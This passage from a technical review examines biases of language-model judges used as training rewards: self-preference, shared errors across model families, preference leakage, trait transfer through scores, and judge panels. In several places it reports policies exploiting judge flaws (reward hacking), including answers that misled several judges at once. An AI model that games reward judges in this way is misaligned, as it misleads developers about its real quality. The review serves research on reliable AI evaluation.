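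If a judge passes 15% of its own failed outputs and 10% of other models' failed outputs, the ratio is 1.5. General leniency raises both shares, so it doesn't by itself push the ratio above 1. The table gives the ratios for six of the 12 judges. A program can check the criteria for instructions and code. The medical criteria come from HealthBench, where the majority verdict of five judges served as the reference.

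| Judge | Following instructions | Code passing its tests | Medical criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

GPT-5's high ratio of 20 is between two small error rates, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly. A strong model's remaining failures may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest group. GPT-5's ratio on instructions shows little, because its margin of error runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

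On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its scoring of other models would predict. Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher, and Llama 4 Maverick showed no self-preference. Self-preference therefore varies with the judge and the task, and a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a single constant.

Hiding who wrote an answer does little to stop a judge from favouring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges ranked them, and telling judges who had written each answer made the effect about 8% smaller. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own. They probably respond to features of the text, which fits the finding in *Beyond the Surface* (2025) that rewriting answers in one common style reduced self-preference.

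*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. With their stricter control, however, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, including an increase in self-preference in Qwen models.

### When does self-preference reach the policy?

Under GRPO, much of a judge's self-preference would cancel, because all the answers in a group come from the same policy and would get the same bonus. The bias affects training only if some of the policy's answers resemble the judge's writing more than others. Those answers then get higher rewards, and the policy moves towards the judge's style. Studies of self-preference compare answers from different models, so they don't measure this effect. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make reward hacking start sooner, but they did not train a policy to test this.

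A fixed bonus does matter when the preference data mix answers from several models. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, for instance, GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with those from GPT-3.5, a model from its own family.

### Judges that share a model's mistakes

A judge from another company may not avoid the problem, because unrelated models can still behave alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity using the formula for Cohen's kappa with new definitions of observed and expected agreement.

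Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, calculated from the probabilities they assign to the options. Expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models of the same accuracy. If both are right 70% of the time and each question has four options, independent models would agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on the same wrong answer 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), for an expected agreement of 52%. If the two models actually agree on 76% of questions, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

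Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to thousands of hard exam questions, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge marked it, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%.

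The researchers call this affinity bias, after recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. If it treats a false statement as true, it will pass every answer that repeats the statement, regardless of who wrote it. Under either explanation, the policy earns reward in training for agreeing with the judge's errors and loses reward for correcting them.

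Differences between models can also help. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The more similar the two models' initial mistakes were on a task, the less the larger model gained (correlation −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap). The experiment used models from 2024 and labels for questions with right answers, rather than rewards. Still, the result gives developers a reason to prefer a judge whose knowledge differs from the policy's.

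### Preferences that leak through training data

Many models first learn from answers that a stronger model wrote. If that stronger model later acts as judge, it may favour the model trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the fine-tuned models' answers.

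For each pair of judges, the leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The excess is expressed as a percentage of that average, and the score is the mean of the two students' percentages. If judge 1 gives its own student a 60% win rate and judge 2 gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. If judge 2 also gives its own student 60% and judge 1 gives that student 40%, the pair's score is 20%.

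With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias depends heavily on which models are involved. Li and colleagues then kept the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and varied the training method and the link between teacher and judge.

| What changed | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
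| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative of the judge wrote them | 2.8% |
| Judge only chose between pairs of answers (DPO) | 5.2% |
| Judge's answers appeared as examples in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

The DPO result is the closest to a training reward, because the judge supplied preferences instead of answers to copy. A score of 5.2% would result if each student got 52.6% of the wins under its own judge and 47.4% under the other. The effect is much smaller than from copying, and without repeated runs, part of it could be chance. It is also unclear how much of it is bias, because a policy trained on a judge's preferences should do well with that judge, and the score doesn't show which judge was right about quality.

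Li and colleagues found that the judges could not reliably identify their students' answers, though a small trained classifier identified the right student 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic patterns, the score for a GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. The students had apparently picked up surface patterns that the judges rewarded without recognising their source.

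This bias can distort evaluations as well as rewards, and may have done so when an OpenAI model graded the policies in the five-judge experiment. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for evaluation, but warns that the bias may persist because models from different developers learn from overlapping text.

### Can a trait travel through scores alone?

In all these cases, someone reading the answers could in principle see what the judge liked. Earlier work on "subliminal learning" showed that a model fine-tuned on another model's number sequences can acquire that model's traits, even though the numbers have no apparent connection to those traits. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge's scores could also pass on its traits when the policy trains only on its own writing.

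The policies were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Each judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, given a liking for one animal either by an instruction that began "You love elephants" or by fine-tuning on 400 examples. The policy wrote only lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27. The reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to the list, so the judge never wrote a verdict. Training used GRPO for 80 steps, with eight lists per prompt. Lists that broke the rules, for instance by naming one of the animals, got the lowest reward in their group.

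For every run, Kim and Choi trained a second policy from the same starting weights and on the same prompts, with a judge that liked a different animal. They measured each policy's preference as the log-probability of naming the first animal minus that of naming the second, averaged over 40 statements. The transfer is half the difference between the two policies' changes:

S = ½ × (change under the elephant judge − change under the tiger judge)

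In one setting, the second run showed that a large shift had nothing to do with which animal the judge liked. A Llama policy that wrote numbers for an elephant-loving judge moved 0.79 towards elephants, but with a tiger-loving judge it moved 0.88 towards elephants, so S was −0.04. Without the second run, the first result would have looked like strong transfer.

Kim and Choi combined two policies, two ways of creating the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 settings. They excluded two because the policy wrote too few valid lists. After correcting for the number of tests, they found transfer in 17 of the remaining 46, always towards the judge's animal. Without that correction, chance alone would produce about two positive results in that direction. They did not detect transfer in the other 29 settings, but it may still have occurred there.

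The shifts were small. The relative likelihood of the two animals differs between the paired policies by a factor of e^(2S), so an S of 0.035 means a 7% difference. Across the 17 settings, the difference ranged from about 2% to 18%.

### How the ranking within a group carries the trait

Rewarding a policy for the numbers it writes can change its preference for animals because the same parameters produce both. Making one list of numbers more likely also shifts the policy slightly towards elephants or tigers. Let k be this shift, positive for elephants, and let d be half the difference between the advantages that the elephant judge and the tiger judge give the list. At the first training step, the transfer is approximately proportional to the sum of d × k over all lists.

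The next table uses four imaginary lists. Both pairs of judges change their scores by equal amounts when the favourite animal changes.

| List | Side effect k | d, judges built from the policy's own model | d, judges from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Sum of d × k | | +0.6 | 0 |

The first pair of judges raises the scores of lists that happen to push the policy towards elephants, so its preference shifts. The second pair raises the scores of a different set of lists, whose effects on the preference cancel out. Whatever the elephant and tiger judges have in common drops out of d almost entirely, so a small difference between them can matter even though shared preferences make up over 96% of a judge's effect on the scores.

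The judges relied on trivial cues. With invented words, they favoured lists that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, naming the animal in the instruction made the judge favour larger or smaller numbers, regardless of the animal's real size. Replacing "love" with "hate" left these number preferences largely unchanged. In training, transfer occurred in five of six settings with "love", three with "hate" and two with a neutral mention. This suggests that part of what the judges passed on was an association with the animal's name rather than a liking for the animal.

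Two interventions support this account. In two settings, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and used only the average as the reward, which removed the difference between the judges. Transfer disappeared, though the policies changed as much as before. In another test, they replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that kept only their order. Transfer did not detectably change, so the ranking alone was enough to produce it.

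### How far does this result reach?

When the judge came from the other model family, Kim and Choi detected transfer in none of the 46 settings. They also found none in 16 combinations with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, half of them from the policy's own family. These judges still scored lists differently depending on their favourite animal, but they favoured different lists than the policy's own model did (correlation of at most 0.12). With only eight pairs of runs per setting, the comparisons could have missed small effects. When all settings were pooled, though, transfer was clearly stronger with the policy's own model as judge.

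A shift in probability also rarely changed the policy's answers about its favourite animal. Answers changed in two of the 12 settings where the researchers sampled them, and neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

They repeated the experiment with judges that valued rude, harsh or persuasive answers, in 12 settings with 40 pairs of runs each. By the end of training, they found transfer in six settings, with the policy moving toward the judge's trait in four and away from it in two. Qwen policies came to describe themselves as harsher after writing only meaningless strings for a judge that valued harshness. When the policies chose between two descriptions of themselves, their choices never shifted by more than about one percentage point.

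Unlike the judge here, judges in training usually read meaningful answers, come from a different model than the policy, and return a verdict or rating too coarse to preserve most tiny differences in score. Developers are most exposed to the effect if they use a model as its own judge and take the reward directly from its probabilities. Lee and colleagues' expected score would also preserve some of the tiny differences. Nobody can infer from policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters how strong the effect would be in a large model.

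### Values that come from the reward model's own past

When developers train a separate reward model on a judge's labels, the reward also depends on which language model they build the reward model from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built from Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

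Earlier work by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest to versions of "Freedom". The pattern held across 54 prompts. Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and independence higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same contrast before being turned into reward models.

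To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Training on more data reduced it further, and roughly 100,000 preference pairs nearly closed it. A third reward model, built from Qwen, still differed from both after that many pairs.

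Christian and colleagues did not train a policy with these rewards, but the standard theory of RLHF shows what would follow. The ideal trained policy has

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how much the reward counts against staying close to the starting model. If "Freedom" earns 0.5 more than "Love" and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of "Freedom" over "Love" by e^0.5, or 1.65. A Llama policy trained with a Llama reward model would start with the same leaning that the reward then strengthens. How much this matters in long answers, where the wording of a single value seldom decides the score, is unknown.

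### Would one popular judge make models more alike?

If many developers trained with the same judge, their models might acquire the same preferences and blind spots, though this is a conjecture. The closest evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, who sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

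Shared feedback could contribute to that trend, but so could overlapping training text or fine-tuning on answers from the same few strong models. Goel and colleagues did not record which judge, if any, trained each model, so their data can't separate these causes.

Convergence would probably also be only partial. Llama and Gemma reward models trained on identical preference data still ended up with different values, and in Kim and Choi's experiments the same pair of animals sometimes transferred to one policy but not to the other. Strong, visible preferences are more likely to spread than faint ones. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's preference for long answers would probably push policies from different developers toward longer answers.

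## Does using several judges, or checking against people, remove the dependence?

One way to reduce the effect of a judge's bias is to add judges that don't share it, then average their scores or take a majority vote. The mathematical case for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more accurate as voters are added, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If the voters are right less than half the time, adding more makes the majority less accurate. With nine independent judges who are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 38% of the time.

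In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues tested the idea with models that are now obsolete. Three small models from different companies each decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer, and the majority decided the verdict. The table gives each judge's agreement with human verdicts (kappa) on three sets of questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
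|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less. Part of that lead came from GPT-4's prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. The panel beat its own best member by at most 0.014 in kappa and did slightly worse than that member on HotpotQA. Its main advantage was not having to know in advance which member would be best.

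### How many independent votes a panel contains

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent errors, but language models often make the same mistakes. A formula from survey statistics shows how much this costs. Record each judge's error on an item as 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let v be the variance of these errors and φ their average correlation between pairs of judges. The share of k judges who are wrong then has variance

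v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

For m independent judges, the variance would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With no correlation, m equals k, but it drops to 1 when correlation is perfect, however many judges there are. In between, adding judges cannot raise m above 1/φ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the tasks tested everyday inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each of these items, and their most common label counted as correct. In the fourth task, the judge chose the better answer in pairs from RewardBench. Each task had 1,000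 items.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes of the nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge's accuracy | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Effective votes of ten people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 | – |

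On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation would raise it to at most 2.56. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time.

The human figures are estimates. Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the pool of 100, so the figures describe a new random group of people for each item. A trained team that judged every item together would probably share more errors. The figures also measure only how much people's errors overlap, not how accurate each person was.

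Some of the models' correlation must come from items that are hard for everyone. To allow for this, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed, but this explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%. The adjustment may be too small, because items can be hard for models even when people agree on them. Still, the nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguous items don't explain all of the correlation.

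Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed the count, and letting the judges reason first lowered it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, except for one method that helped on some tasks and did harm on another.

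A much larger panel did no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 judges on the same three inference tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, such as a 60–30–10 split between three labels. By that measure, the 32 judges did as well as two to four randomly chosen people, depending on the task. The number of votes a panel is worth therefore depends on what it is used to estimate.

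### Why different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that the overlap extends far beyond these panels. Across 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Tempting wrong options and mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this agreement.

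Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with another measure of similarity. A developer who replaces every model on a panel with a stronger one may therefore get fewer errors, but a larger proportion of them may be shared.

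Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A panel of judges doesn't solve this problem if its members have the same gaps in their knowledge.

### How a panel can still beat every member

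In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a panel was more accurate than any of its members, though it had hardly more effective votes than Kohli's. Its 21 judges came from running seven models with three prompts each. They read 12,726 product listings in four languages and decided whether a stated attribute, such as a laptop stand's colour, was correct, incorrect or impossible to tell from the text. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 effective votes. The panel was right 95.2% of the time, and the best single judge 92.1%.

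The effective number of votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap, which alone doesn't determine whether the majority beats the best judge. Suppose three judges each make 10 errors on 100 answers. All three are wrong on the same four answers, and their other errors never coincide. The majority makes only four errors, so it beats every judge, although the panel has just 1.8 effective votes. Now suppose the first judge improves and makes only two errors, both among those four answers. The other two judges are still wrong on all four, so the majority still makes four errors and is now worse than the best judge. The effective number of votes has hardly changed, at 1.7.

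Kohli's panel was closer to the second case on SNLI, where the best judge was 6.5 points more accurate than the majority. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time (calculated here from the reported error rates), so the panel beat the average judge by 4.5 points but only matched the best one. Kohli says the result differs from Verga and colleagues' because they compared their panel with the average judge, but Verga and colleagues' table shows the panel ahead of every member on two of the three sets.

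The judges' typical accuracy matters too. The share of judges who are wrong on an item has a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p) / m), where p is the average error rate. In *SynthAVE*, p was 12% and the standard deviation was 0.20, so the share had to be nearly two standard deviations above average for half the judges to be wrong. On MNLI, p was 32.5%, and the share had to be only about half a standard deviation above average. The comparison is rough because both tasks had three labels, so a label could win with less than half the votes.

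For a developer worried about choosing the wrong judge, how much accuracy varies between possible panels matters more than the average. Scarinci and colleagues measured the accuracy of every combination of models.

| Panel | Number of judges | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 76.3% | 88.0% | 92.1% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 81.0% | 89.9% | 92.9% |
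| Three models, three prompts each | 9 | 91.9% | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| Five models, three prompts each | 15 | 94.1% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Seven models, three prompts each | 21 | – | 95.2% | – |

The worst single judge was 16 points less accurate than the best, but the worst panel of three models was less than 3 points behind the best panel of three. Any two panels of five share at least three of the seven models, so their scores are bound to be close. The narrow range among panels of three is more informative because two of those panels can have no model in common. Using different models helped more than using different prompts. With only three judges, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

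These figures probably overstate the panel's accuracy. The program that generated the listings also labeled them, and the researchers accepted a label without human review whenever the panel's majority matched it. This covered 88.9% of the items. An expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels overturned 12, which implies that the panel's accuracy was about 93.1%. If the best judge had been right on every item where the panel and the label were both wrong, its accuracy would have been 94.2%. A second expert overturned only 5, which would leave the panel at least 1.3 points ahead. The panel probably beat its best member, but perhaps by less than the reported 3 points.

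Choosing judges that differ from one another can also improve a panel. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with models that ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points because the strong models they removed mostly voted the same way. But they needed the correct labels to find these replacements, and AI-generated rewards are most useful on tasks where such labels are scarce.

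### Training on several reward models

Researchers combined reward models before they tried combining prompted judges. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) both found that training a policy with several reward models at once reduces over-optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, the policy exploited some flaws that all the reward models shared.

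Combining scores conservatively makes exploitation harder. For example, a developer can use the lowest score instead of the average. If three reward models give an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, its reward is then 0.2 rather than 0.63, so an answer earns a high reward only if all three models score it highly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which reviews this literature, reports that conservative combinations can reduce over-optimization substantially, especially when the preference labels are noisy.

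*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging several reward models brings the policy's true reward closer to the best achievable if each model's errors are unbiased. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so four times as many would roughly halve it. If the reward models share a flaw, the shortfall stops shrinking at a level set by that flaw.

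### Training on two judges

*Judging the Judges*, which compared five judges, also tested rewards from pairs of judges. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 both rated every answer and the reward was the plain average of their ratings, the policy scored 0.307 on HealthBench, compared with 0.296 after training with Gemini alone and 0.338 with DeepSeek alone. Averaging the two judges therefore gave a worse result than using DeepSeek alone.

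Averaging two judges' scores doesn't necessarily give them equal influence under GRPO. Suppose one judge scores four answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and another scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The judges rank the answers in opposite orders, but the averages are 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. After GRPO rescales these averages, the advantages are the same as if the first judge had scored the answers alone, because the first judge's scores are more spread out. Standardising each judge's scores within the group before averaging would avoid this.

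Liu, Harrington and colleagues added two steps of their own. The first gives more weight to the more confident judge. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the probabilities it assigns to the five digits give an expected rating E and a variance. The weight and the reward are

c = 1 / (1 + variance)

reward = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / (5 × (c₁ + c₂))

If the first judge gives a 4 with probability 1, then E₁ is 4 and c₁ is 1. If the second gives a 2 or a 4 with equal probability, then E₂ is 3, the variance is 1 and c₂ is 0.5. The reward is 5.5 / 7.5, or 0.73, compared with 0.70 for a plain average.

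The second step removes answers on which the judges disagree strongly. If their ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale (1.2 points), the answer's reward becomes the average reward of the remaining answers in its group. Its advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. In the example, the ratings differ by 1 point, so the answer stays. If the second judge were split evenly between 1 and 4, its expected rating would be 2.5, and the answer would be removed.

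The table shows the HealthBench scores of the resulting policies. Confidence weighting needs the judges' probabilities, which Gemini's interface didn't provide, so the team tested it with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini.

| Source of the reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | – |
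| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements dropped | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, disagreements dropped | 0.295 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, both steps | 0.364 | 0.355 |

Using both steps gave the best policy according to both evaluation judges, and that policy led on all seven HealthBench themes. Judge fees for the run came to $4.46, about a quarter of what GPT-4o cost as a single judge. The evidence for each step separately is weaker. Dropping disagreements improved the policy with the first pair of judges, but with the second pair it gave a worse policy than either judge alone. The first pair's improvement over DeepSeek also disappeared when GLM-5.3-Flash graded the answers.

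The result depended heavily on the settings. With the second pair and both steps, lowering the threshold from 30% of the scale to 25% reduced the score from 0.365 to 0.235 on the half of HealthBench used to select the settings. Two other confidence formulas produced policies worse than the untrained model. The winning setting scored 0.362 on the other half, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain its success. A lucky training run could still explain part of it, because both halves tested the same policy. On the science questions, where the team repeated the training, accuracy was 41.2% with two judges and 40.6% with the best single judge, not a significant difference.

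The filter also drops disputed answers instead of correcting their rewards. GPT-4o-mini approved the answer that contradicted the bone-marrow rubric, and a DeepSeek model disagreed. Dropping the answer withheld the undeserved reward, but it also meant the policy received no penalty. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the filter could discard cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem. If both judges miss the problem, they agree, and the answer keeps its reward.

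### Regrading with a judge from another family

Another safeguard is to have a judge from another family grade the finished policy, as GLM-5.3-Flash did in the five-judge comparison.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same check to a system that improves an agent's written instructions instead of its parameters. OpenAI models judged the agent's citations, and the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on new topics. The improvement persisted when a judge from another model family did the grading, so it wasn't limited to OpenAI's judges.

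Regrading can reveal habits that only one family rewards, but it misses errors that both families make. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how common those are. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation φ, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors on those claims have a correlation of 0.36. Both models then accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but using a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. A more accurate second model from the same family can therefore reduce shared errors more than a model from another family that is only as accurate as the first.

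Gorbett and colleagues measured this with 15 open models from five families. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict of true or false from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate of shared errors was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

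They also describe a test that finds some shared errors without any labels. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. The test can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are consistent.

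None of these measurements covers answers that a policy has learned to write for a judge. One such policy's answers misled a Qwen training judge, an OpenAI reference judge and GPT-4.1, so they would have passed a check by a judge from a second model family.

### Testing a judge against people

Only a comparison with human verdicts can reveal errors that models share but people don't. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a standard way to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model each match the remaining people. On ten datasets, only some of the six models they tested could replace people.

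The original test needs the same people to label every item, but *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the mixed group is nearly as high as within the all-human group. About 100 items are often enough. In experiments with real data, models passed in about half of the cases. Whether they passed depended most on the task, which fits the earlier evidence that a judge's validity varies by task.

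Passing means that the model agrees with a group of people as well as another person would, on the kind of item tested. Passing doesn't show that the group is right, so the test won't catch a misconception that people and models share. The test can also miss a rare flaw that the policy would later learn to exploit, because a single error hardly affects the average agreement. Repeating the test on new samples from the policy during training would make such a flaw easier to catch.

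### How much human labelling a judge can save

People can also correct a judge's scores instead of just approving or rejecting the judge. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a policy's 10,000 answers. People check 200 of those answers and pass 70%, while the judge passed 80% of the same 200. Subtracting the 10-point difference gives a corrected pass rate of 70% for the whole set. The judge's many verdicts make this estimate more precise than the 200 human verdicts alone, but only if the judge is usually right about which answers pass.

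At best, with unlimited verdicts from the judge and optimal weighting, the number of human labels needed falls to 1 − r² times the original number, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. An r of 0.5 reduces the number of labels by 25%, and r must exceed 0.71 to reduce it by more than half.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025 that this saving is limited, as Kohli reports. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half, so an evaluation that would take 1,000 human labels still takes at least 500. The limit applies when a policy has caught up with the best available judge, which is when developers would most like to save labour.

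Their theorem is about estimating a model's average performance, and correcting an average does little for a training reward. Subtracting 10 points from every answer's score would fix the pass rate in the example, but GRPO would cancel the change and update the policy exactly as before. Human labels can improve the update only if they show which answers to the same prompt the judge has misjudged. A developer could use those labels to rewrite the rubric, retrain the judge or choose another one, but would then need new labels to check whether the change had worked.
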